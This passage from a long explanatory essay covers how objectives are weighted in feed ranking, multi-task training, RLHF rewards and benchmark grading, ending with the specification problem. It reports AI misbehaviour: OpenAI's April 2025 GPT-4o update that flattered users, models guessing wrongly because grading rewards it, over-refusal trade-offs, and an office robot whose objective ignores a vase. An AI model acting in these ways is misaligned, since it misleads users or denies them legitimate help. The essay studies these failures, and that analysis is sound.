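Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 6, while clicks have a value-faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1. Likes are three times as good a sign of value, but the best weights are 0.5 for likes and 1 for clicks, which put the better item first 87% of the time. Weighting each behaviour by its value-faithfulness alone, so that likes count three times as much as clicks, would lower this to 83%.

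The formula also helps assess X's practice of giving rare actions larger weights. If one action is a tenth as common as another, and both the difference between good and bad posts and the typical prediction error are a tenth as large, the error's variance is a hundredth as large and the best weight is ten times as large. But if the error comes from counting a limited number of events, the variance is only about a tenth as large, and the best weight stays the same. Rarity alone therefore does not justify a larger weight, because the best weight also depends on how accurately X can predict the action, which the published weights do not show.

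Creators complicate the choice of weights by responding to them. In the model, two creators put effort into attracting each behaviour in proportion to its weight divided by how hard it is to manipulate. If clicks have twice the weight of likes and are a fifth as hard to manipulate, creators put ten times as much effort into attracting clicks. Manipulation is equally hard for both creators, so they make the same effort and their efforts cancel out. The user still sees the better item just as often, and only the creators lose, because their effort is wasted.

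This conclusion assumes that the value of each item is fixed, so that a misleading title can win clicks without making the item worse. Facebook's experience contradicts this assumption, because the Polish party said it had changed its posts themselves. If every party becomes more negative, their efforts may still cancel out in the ranking, but voters read worse posts. A platform that cares about its users should therefore give less weight to behaviours that are easy to manipulate, even though, in the model, the only reason to do so is to benefit creators.

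Milli, Pierson and Garg also applied their method to about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. Their weights gave users more value than weights that ignored the variance. They also reduced misinformation and favoured more reputable websites, although the researchers' definition of value included neither aim. These results come from existing data, so they do not show how publishers would have responded to the new weights.

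### How much the companies chose

Employees at Facebook and X set their weights deliberately, unlike the many designers who leave a threshold at 0.5. Facebook's employees surveyed tens of thousands of people, argued over the numbers and tested them before the launch. X's engineers have changed the weight of "not interested" at least four times since August 2026.

Many of the effects do not appear to have been intended. The leaked documents contain no evidence that anyone at Facebook wanted political parties to become more negative. Nobody could have predicted this from the surveys, because they asked people which feedback they valued under the old system, and the parties changed their posts in response to the new one. Some effects do not come from the weights. In July 2026, for example, MediaPost reported that X had fixed a fault that may have been filling people's feeds with posts from accounts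 they did not follow.

But Facebook later learned about the effects of its weights. An employee had warned about controversial posts, a memo had described the incentives for publishers by November 2018, and data scientists had confirmed the problem with angry reactions in 2019. Facebook did not cut the weight on angry reactions to zero until the autumn of 2020. For at least part of that time, it was choosing the weight's effects as well as its value. It may have believed that a lower weight would reduce activity on the site, but it could have tested this, and activity did not fall when it set the weight to zero.

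Outsiders have much less information. They cannot infer a cost ratio from X's weights as they can from a threshold, because the weights also depend on how common each action is and are only one step in the ranking. To judge what X has chosen, they would need to know how the feed changes when a weight changes. Only the company can know that, and only if it has run the test, as Narayanan said of the boost for paying subscribers.

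## Weights that combine several training objectives, from multi-task networks to language models

X applies its weights after its model makes its predictions, but designers also weight objectives during training, when one network has to do several jobs. A self-driving car, for example, may need to label every pixel of a camera image as road, person or car, tell one car from another, and estimate how far away everything is. A network that shares most of its calculations among the three jobs runs faster than three separate networks, and what it learns for one job can help with another.

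Training needs a single number to reduce, so the designer usually adds up the losses:

L = w_1 × L_1 + w_2 × L_2 + … + w_k × L_k

where L_i is the loss on task i and w_i is its weight. It is tempting to read the weights as a list of priorities, but there are two problems with doing so.

### Equal weights are not equal priorities

Suppose the car's network has an average squared error of 4 square metres on distance and a cross-entropy of 0.5 on pixel labels. If an engineer starts recording distances in centimetres, the distance error becomes 40,000 square centimetres. With the same weights, distance errors now count 10,000 times as much, although nobody has decided that distance matters more. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) pointed out in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* that the best weights depend on the unit of measurement.

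In *GradNorm* (2017), Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues trained a network on two artificial tasks that were alike except that the outputs of one were 100 times as large. With equal weights, the task with the larger outputs stopped the network from learning the other one.

Two teams trained networks on the same street photographs, CityScapes, and ended up with very different weights. Kendall and colleagues searched for good weights and chose 0.89 for labelling pixels, 0.01 for separating objects and 0.10 for estimating distance. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, used only pixel labels and distance, and most of their networks with the best trade-offs had a weight below 0.2 for pixel labels. Pixel labels therefore had about nine times the weight of distance in Kendall's work and usually less than a quarter of it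 in Xin's. The teams used different networks and training set-ups, and in Xin's the loss for pixel labels was about ten times as large as the loss for distance. Neither set of weights is evidence of what the researchers thought was most important for a car to get right.

### Compromises that no weights can reach

The second problem remains even if every loss is on a sensible scale. Suppose a designer can choose among three networks, which score as follows on two tasks (higher is better):

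| Network | Task 1 | Task 2 | Weighted total, with weight w on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never has the highest total. But the designer may well want C, since it is the only network that can do both tasks at all. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other network on the list does better on one task without doing worse on the other. Such options together form the Pareto front, and *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes that weighted sums can find only the parts of it that bulge outwards. The string that Provost and Fawcett stretched over the ROC chart misses some classifiers for the same reason.

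Choosing between A and B by coin toss would give an average of 0.5 on each task, which beats C on both. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that weights can reach the whole front if designers may mix networks at random in this way. Whether that helps depends on the use. A car that could either detect pedestrians or estimate distances, depending on a coin toss, would be unsafe to drive despite its good average.

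The problem does not arise if every loss is convex, roughly meaning that its graph is bowl-shaped, because each point on the front can then be reached with some set of weights. It also does not arise if a network is large enough to do every task as well as possible at once, since any positive weights will then do. Hu and colleagues studied a case where neither condition holds, a linear network too small to do every task as well as possible.

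In the smallest such network, which passes everything through one internal number, they found that whether weights can reach the whole front depends on how the tasks' best predictions correlate. Reversing the sign of a task's output doesn't change how well the network can do, because the network can reverse it back. Weights can reach the whole front if some choice of signs leaves no pair of tasks negatively correlated. Two tasks always meet this condition, but three tasks fail to meet it if the first and second rise together, the second and third rise together, and the first falls as the third rises. As the number of tasks grows, meeting the condition by chance quickly becomes very unlikely.

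They checked this on data from a robot, using three tasks that fail the test. They tried 100,000 random sets of weights, and nearly all the resulting models did well on one or two tasks but worse on the rest. Two methods that do not rely on fixed weights found balanced models that none of the 100,000 sets had produced. However, the network they tested had only one internal number, so it was far simpler than the networks in a car.

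### Letting training choose the weights

Searching for weights by hand is slow, since each attempt means training the network again. Kendall and colleagues proposed learning the weights along with everything else. For two tasks with squared error, their loss is

L_1 / (2s_1²) + L_2 / (2s_2²) + ln(s_1 × s_2)

where s_1 and s_2 are the network's estimates of how noisy each task is. A noisier task gets a smaller weight, and the last term stops the network from declaring everything noisy to escape the loss.

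For a fixed L_1, the formula is smallest when s_1² equals L_1, which makes the weight 1 / (2L_1). A distance error of 4 square metres gets a weight of 1/8, and the same error of 40,000 square centimetres gets 1/80,000, so the choice of unit no longer matters. Substituting these weights back in leaves, apart from a constant,

½ × ln(L_1) + ½ × ln(L_2)

In effect, the method measures improvement proportionally, so halving the loss on one task counts as much as halving it on the other.

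These are Kendall and colleagues' results on small versions of the street photographs. The first column of figures measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap, so higher is better, and for the other two lower is better:

| Training | Pixel labels | Object error (pixels) | Depth error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate networks | 59.4% | 4.61 | 0.640 |
| Equal weights | 50.1% | 3.79 | 0.592 |
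| Searched weights | 62.8% | 3.61 | 0.549 |
| Learned weights | 63.4% | 3.50 | 0.522 |

Equal weights made the pixel labels much worse than a separate network would have, while the learned weights improved all three tasks.

GradNorm, the method of Chen and colleagues, measures the size of each task's gradient in the layers that the tasks share, and how far each task's loss has fallen since the start of training. It then adjusts the weights so that slower tasks have larger gradients. If one loss is still at 80% of its starting value and another is down to 40%, the slower task's gradient should be 2^α times as large, where the designer chooses α. With α = 1.5, which Chen and colleagues used on photographs of rooms, that is 2.8 times. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey, describes the aim as balancing the pace of learning, without regard to how noisy each task is.

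Both methods help with the problem of scale, but a designer who cares more about one task still has to specify that priority. Distances to pedestrians at night are noisy, so Kendall and colleagues' method would give them a low weight, although a driver would want a high one. GradNorm would put the most emphasis on a task that the network cannot learn, because its loss never falls. Kendall and colleagues found that usually no single weighting was best for every task, and asked whether the problem is even well defined without a higher-level goal.

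### Simple weights catch up

By 2022 there were many such methods, most of them said to beat a plain weighted sum. Two groups tested these claims that year. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, set every weight to 1 and added standard precautions against overfitting, such as stopping training early. No specialised method consistently did better in tests that ranged from recognising overlapping digits to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They suggested that the specialised methods had worked mostly by reducing overfitting.

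Xin and colleagues at Google tuned the weights instead. In one test, they trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which on average works like changing the weight on French. Each specialised method gave results on the curve already traced by these simple mixtures. In most runs, the methods barely changed the weights they were supposed to adjust.

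The specialised methods also slowed training, from about 12 steps a second to about 5. In roughly the same computing time, Xin and colleagues could use fixed weights to train a network four times as deep, which translated both languages better.

Part of the earlier disagreement probably came from careless tuning. For a set of celebrity photographs with 40 labels each, published error rates for the plain weighted sum ranged from 8.7% to 10.0%. In Xin and colleagues' own tests, the best and worst methods differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

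Kurin and colleagues did well with every weight at 1, but Xin and colleagues found that balancing the losses was crucial on the street photographs. Xin and colleagues also showed that the ranking of the specialised methods depends on how much each task counts towards the final score. A method called MGDA ranks above GradNorm if French counts for 90% of the score, but below it if the two languages count equally. A researcher who ranks methods by a simple average is therefore also setting priorities, by treating every task as equally important.

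Hu and colleagues' proof does not contradict these experiments, which used far larger networks. But as they point out, nobody has a theory of why fixed weights work so well in networks of that size. For now, a designer has good reason to try a range of fixed weights first, then pick from the results according to what the network is for.

### The reward and the leash

Companies train chatbots with a weighted sum too. After a language model has learned to write from a large body of text, developers commonly train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score the answers. They then adjust the language model to raise

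average reward − β × divergence

The divergence measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of ln(p / p_0), where p and p_0 are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model, respectively, assign to an answer.

The penalty is needed because reward models make mistakes. A reward model is trained on people's judgments of answers like those the starting model wrote, so its scores become less reliable as answers become less like those. Without a penalty, training could produce odd text that happens to score well.

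The model that does best on this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to p_0 × e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose the starting model gives a candid answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the flattering one a point higher:

| β | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
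| 0.1 | 99.96% |

β sets how far a given advantage in reward can move the model from its starting point. If the reward model scores flattery too highly, a large β limits the damage, but it limits the benefit just as much where the reward model's scores are right. The choice of β reflects how much the designer trusts the reward model, and does not address whether the reward model should score candour above flattery. Its effect also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

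### Combining helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a single reward model on two kinds of comparison, one about which answer was more helpful and one from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore depended partly on how much of each kind of data they used, which acted as an implicit weight. The two aims conflicted, and models that leaned too far towards harmlessness became evasive.

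*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of openly released models, describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, but Meta still trained each on a mixture of data. After extensive experiments, it used 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data for the safety model.

Meta used one score at a time rather than adding the two. It used the safety score if the prompt was of a kind likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Suppose that, for an ordinary prompt, one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, and a second scores 0.3 and 0.95. A weighted sum with 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety gives the first 0.66 and the second 0.50, which favors the unsafe answer. Meta's rule gives them 0.10 and 0.3, so the safe answer ranks higher.

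However, the reward changes abruptly at the threshold. If the first answer's safety score rose from 0.14 to 0.16, its reward would jump from 0.14 to 0.9. On ordinary prompts, once the safety score is above the threshold, raising it more does not increase the reward.

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University published in 2023, replaced the weight with a limit. A second network scores the harm in each answer, with positive scores for harmful answers and negative ones for harmless answers. Training then raises the average reward while keeping the average harm below a set level. It does this by maximising

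reward − λ × harm

and adjusting λ as it goes. While the model exceeds the limit, λ rises, and once there is room to spare, λ falls. There is still a weight, but the designer chooses the limit and training finds the weight that meets it.

The limit applies to an average, so a model can meet it and still give some very harmful answers. If 99 answers have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of 50, the average is −0.49, which is below a limit of zero.

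In 2024 OpenAI's Tong Mu and colleagues described Rule-Based Rewards. A language model checks whether simple statements about each answer are true, such as that it refuses the request or lectures the user. Each statement has a weight, and the method adds the weighted total to the score from an ordinary reward model. The designers specified which kinds of answer should rank above which, then fitted the weights to produce that order. For example, if the ordinary reward model scores a dangerous set of instructions 2 points above a polite refusal, the rules must favour the refusal by more than 2 points. This is a sensible way to handle the problem of scale, because people are better at ranking answers than at giving them numerical scores.

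### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

The company trains such updates with several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. According to the account, the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves, but the account does not include the weights, whereas X gave those for its feed.

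The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data, among other things. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the thumbs data probably made the model more sycophantic.

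Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a candid answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and two new signals each give the flattering answer 0.6 more. The candid answer still leads by 0.4 if only one new signal is added, but it trails by 0.2 if both are, even though the weight on the main signal has not changed.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also gone into the reward, so a model trained to get thumbs-ups could be expected to do well. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model because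 of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The explanation is good evidence of what the company did and tested, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs data contributed. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

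### Weights, limits and strict priorities

OpenAI promised two kinds of remedy. It would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which changes the weighted sum of objectives. It would also let bad behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good, a limit that popularity cannot offset.

The difference is easiest to see with one question and three possible answers. Suppose someone asks about mixing cleaning products:

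| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full detail, no warnings | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Careful advice | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Here is what each rule would choose:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, more than 0.67 on helpfulness | Full detail |
| Weighted sum, 0.13 to 0.66 on helpfulness | Careful advice |
| Weighted sum, less than 0.12 on helpfulness | Refusal |
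| Most helpful answer with safety of at least 0.8 | Careful advice |
| Safest answer, with helpfulness only to break ties | Refusal |

Under a strict priority order, the second objective matters only when scores on the first are exactly tied, which almost never happens with decimal scores. A model that puts safety first would therefore refuse every request to gain a hundredth of a point. Meta's rule avoids this by giving safety priority only when the safety score falls below a threshold or the prompt is risky.

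A limit is easier to discuss than a weight, because people can argue about whether one harmful answer in a thousand is too many. It also keeps its meaning when someone adds a new signal to the reward, whereas the effect of a weight depends on everything else in the sum. But a limit treats everything that meets it as equally good. Raising the limit in the example from 0.8 to 0.95 would force a refusal, and at 0.995 no answer would qualify.

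Limits can also produce compromises that weights cannot. The manual for *Optimization Toolbox* describes a method that minimises one objective and turns the others into limits. Among the three networks A, B and C, asking for the best score on task 1 with at least 0.3 on task 2 selects C. Safe RLHF would alternate between A and B instead, because at any moment it still maximises a weighted sum, and no value of λ puts C first. A language model can combine A and B, since its answers are already partly random, and using A 70% of the time would meet the limit on average. A chatbot that did this could give reckless answers to most people and refuse to answer the rest.

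A weight is a good way to express that some harm is acceptable in exchange for enough benefit, provided that the designer checks what the finished model does. For harms that no benefit should justify, a limit on each answer is better than a limit on the average. Both weights and limits require someone to measure the harm first. A limit on sycophancy would not have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 update, because the company had no launch test for sycophancy.

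## How grading sets the cost of a language model's wrong answer

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and tend to keep changes that raise a model's scores. The scoring rule therefore sets the penalty for mistakes, much as a training reward does. Most benchmarks give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing.

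### The option of not answering

C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 and 1970 when a character-reading machine should decline to answer. The machine could either name a character or reject it and leave it for a person to read. Suppose a misreading costs 1, a correct reading costs nothing and a rejection costs c. If the most likely character has probability p, naming it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Rejection is cheaper when c < 1 − p, or

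p < 1 − c

If a misreading costs $1 and having a clerk read the character costs 10 cents, the machine should name only the characters it is at least 90% sure of and reject the rest, leaving them to the clerk. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that with two possible characters, rejection is worthwhile only if it costs less than half as much as a misreading, because a random guess costs that much on average.

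The same reasoning works when the two errors have different costs. In the bowel screening programme, with a cost ratio of 10, suppose a specialist can review a doubtful case without error at a cost of 0.5. For a person with risk p, referral has an expected cost of 1 − p and sending them home has an expected cost of 10p, so review has the lowest expected cost for risks between 5% and 50%. Person C, who has a 12% risk, would go to the specialist instead of straight to a colonoscopy.

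*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) adds the reviewer's mistakes to the cost. If the specialist is wrong 5% of the time, reviewing C costs 0.60, less than the 0.88 for referral. If the specialist is wrong 20% of the time, reviewing C costs 0.92, so the programme should refer C directly.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied this reasoning to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so the benchmark penalizes abstaining, which Chow called rejection, as much as an error. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

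Suppose a benchmark tests models on the birthdays of 365 obscure people and counts only correct answers. A model that guesses at random gets about one right and 364 wrong on average, which is still a higher score than a model gets by answering "I don't know" every time.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine, including GPQA (science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its instructions suggested that "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing falsehoods. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found no reward for abstaining in four other popular benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

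Kalai and colleagues proposed that each question should state a confidence target t and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. Abstaining still scores 0, so answering pays when

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − pt − t + pt > 0, which simplifies to p > t. These are the scores for some common targets:

| Grading | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
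|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Target of 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Target of 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| Target of 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

At a confidence target of 0.75, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 at 70%. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a wrong answer as 2 instead of 3, which would put the threshold for answering at 67%. The version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), corrects this. It also describes an equivalent rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

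Some school examinations have long penalised wrong answers, as did earlier hallucination tests. The proposal is new mainly in telling the model the penalty, and in doing so in benchmarks that developers already care about. If the penalty is hidden, the best-scoring model depends on its size, since a harsh penalty favours models that guess less. If the penalty is stated, a single model could adjust to it and do best at every level.

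### Errors that begin before any grading

Kalai and colleagues separately argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, produces false statements even if the text contains none. A model that produces only valid statements must in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid, provided that the model is well calibrated and there are many more possible falsehoods than truths.

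A model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. In a simplified setting, the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Changing how benchmarks grade answers would not remove these errors, but later training could teach a model to abstain instead of stating them. The claim about grading is meant to explain why that training has not done so. *TruthRL* (2025) supports part of this explanation. When its training reward treated abstentions and errors alike, abstention quickly fell almost to zero, while a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for errors preserved some of it. In that experiment, the grade was also the training reward. Leaderboards may have the same effect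 by influencing which models and methods developers choose, but how much they do so is harder to show, and Kalai and colleagues argue for the link without isolating it in an experiment.

### What accuracy leaves out

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, according to the Nature paper.

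The paper also tested a simple precaution on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the precaution.

*Know2Guess* (2026) reports accuracy and abstention separately for smaller open models, using some questions that a model should answer and others on which it should abstain:

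| Model | Right, when it should answer | Abstained, when it should abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 92% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 81% |

Mistral and Llama look similar when graded on accuracy, although Llama answered most of the questions on which it should have abstained. A model can also abstain too often. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered, compared with under 4% for Mistral.

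*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark whose main index scores wrong answers below abstentions. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), it has 6,000 questions in six fields, including health and law, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy yet on it, 57%, but gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the questions whose answers it did not know.

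If those second-hand figures are right, about 38% of the model's answers were wrong. Per 100 questions, it would earn about 19 points with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer and lose about 57 with a penalty of 3. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0. The model might have abstained more if the instructions had stated a penalty of 3.

### Whether stated penalties change behaviour

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule, and others also told the model to reply with just an answer or "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

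| Prompt | No rule | Target 0.5 | Target 0.75 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line to the prompt changed the models' behaviour far more than changing the penalty did. The flat second row could mean that the models gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. But without the extra line, they abstained slightly less as the target rose, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also responded little to the target when the prompt included the line.

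Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that the four models in the Nature paper abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than a model that never answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the stated penalty grew, and their average scores became negative. Telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference.

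Training has had more success, but only after researchers found why earlier attempts failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures to GRPO, a common training method. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

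Suppose two attempts in a group are wrong and two abstain. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, so their average is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each wrong attempt a score of −1 and each abstention +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the final scores are the same. Whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome, the division removes the effect of the penalty's size from the training signal. Most groups contained one or two kinds.

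He and colleagues removed the division and gradually shrank the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the stated penalty, although its accuracy was still short of the 90% target.

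Penalties can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes a training run with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in which the model came to abstain every time. Once every attempt at a question is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and the model can learn nothing more from them.

### Calibration, users and the right penalty

A penalty for wrong answers favors abstaining when a model's confidence is low, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that it does not ensure that this confidence matches the model's true chance of success. A model that is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer at a confidence target of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

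On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, He and colleagues found that their smaller model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points across targets from 0 to 0.9. With ordinary training, without penalties, the shortfall was 39 points.

Another approach is to apply the threshold outside the model, as Elkan advised for classifiers. Moon asked each model separately whether its answer was right, corrected the resulting probabilities using labelled questions, and kept only the answers whose corrected probability was above the threshold. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon applied a correction derived from one set of questions to a harder set, the models scored worse at 0.75 than if they had never answered.

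Better grading also does not change what users reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that training on human feedback favours confident answers whether or not they are correct. The GPT-4o update makes this plausible, since OpenAI believed that users' ratings had helped make the model sycophantic. However, agreeing with people is not the same as guessing facts. A company whose users leave when a chatbot says "I don't know" would have a reason to prefer guessing even if every benchmark penalised it.

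No single penalty can suit both medicine and trivia. The model from He and colleagues declined about half of all questions at a target of 0.9, which may be acceptable to a nurse checking a dose but not to someone doing a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept this, writing that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing an elevator's capacity, and that overstating the capacity on a sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student.

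They propose stating many different targets, even arbitrary ones, and testing whether a model can follow them. A hospital could then choose its own target, as it can choose its own threshold for a calibrated risk score. But with a single target, every wrong answer to a question would still get the same penalty, as under a flat loss, whether it gave an overdose or a harmlessly low dose.

### Refusing too much or too little

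A model may also decline a question it could answer, because the answer might be dangerous. It can err by refusing a harmless request, which wastes the time of someone with a legitimate need, or by answering a dangerous one, which may hurt people who never used the model.

Suppose a company receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and can choose between two versions of its model:

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests answered |
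|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 999 (1%) | 10 (10%) |
| Strict | 2,997 (3%) | 5 (5%) |

The strict version prevents 5 dangerous answers but adds 1,998 needless refusals, so it is better only if one dangerous answer is at least as bad as about 400 needless refusals. If 1,000 of the requests were dangerous and the percentages stayed the same, the figure would be about 40. The two error rates alone are therefore not enough to decide which version is better. A model can sometimes avoid the choice by asking what the information is for or by leaving out the dangerous details, which is similar to Chow's rejection option.

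A developer that measures only one type of error can badly misjudge a model. In Know2Guess, which tests knowledge rather than safety, 67% of the replies from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B were policy refusals. The same tendency to refuse could give it an excellent score on a test made up entirely of dangerous requests.

The company that trains a model usually sets the balance. Meta did this for Llama 2 by choosing the safety score below which helpfulness stopped counting, and OpenAI's researchers did it by specifying which answers should rank above a refusal. A stated confidence target instead lets the person asking choose the penalty for a wrong answer. Users can't have quite the same control over refusals, because someone who wants a dangerous answer would set the penalty for giving it to zero.

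## From error costs to the problem of specifying what an AI system should do

A benchmark that grades answers as right, wrong or missing has a score for everything a model can do in it, but a robot or an automated factory can do things that nobody thought to score. This makes it hard to state a goal for an AI system so that pursuing it produces what people wanted, a difficulty researchers call the specification problem. Choosing error costs seems to be a small version of this problem, though concern about the problem predates cost-sensitive learning.

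In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realized he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points but destroy its own country if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that when a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

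He also described the game-playing programs of the time, which gave numerical weights to things like captured pieces and mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. Newer programs adjusted these weights based on which ones went with wins in past games. This can correct a bad weight for mobility, but not a bad definition of winning. The rules of draughts supply that definition, but in a war game somebody has to write it.

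### Objectives that leave things out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office robot to explain how a written objective goes wrong. If the robot earns a reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. An objective that covers only one part of the world gives no weight to the rest.

Leaving the vase out of the objective sets the cost of breaking it to zero. This is more extreme than leaving a threshold at 0.5, which still counts both kinds of mistake. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points for every second it takes, and going round the vase adds two seconds. It will then smash the vase, however valuable, to save 0.2 points. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty of 50 points for breaking it, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and no designer can list every such accident.

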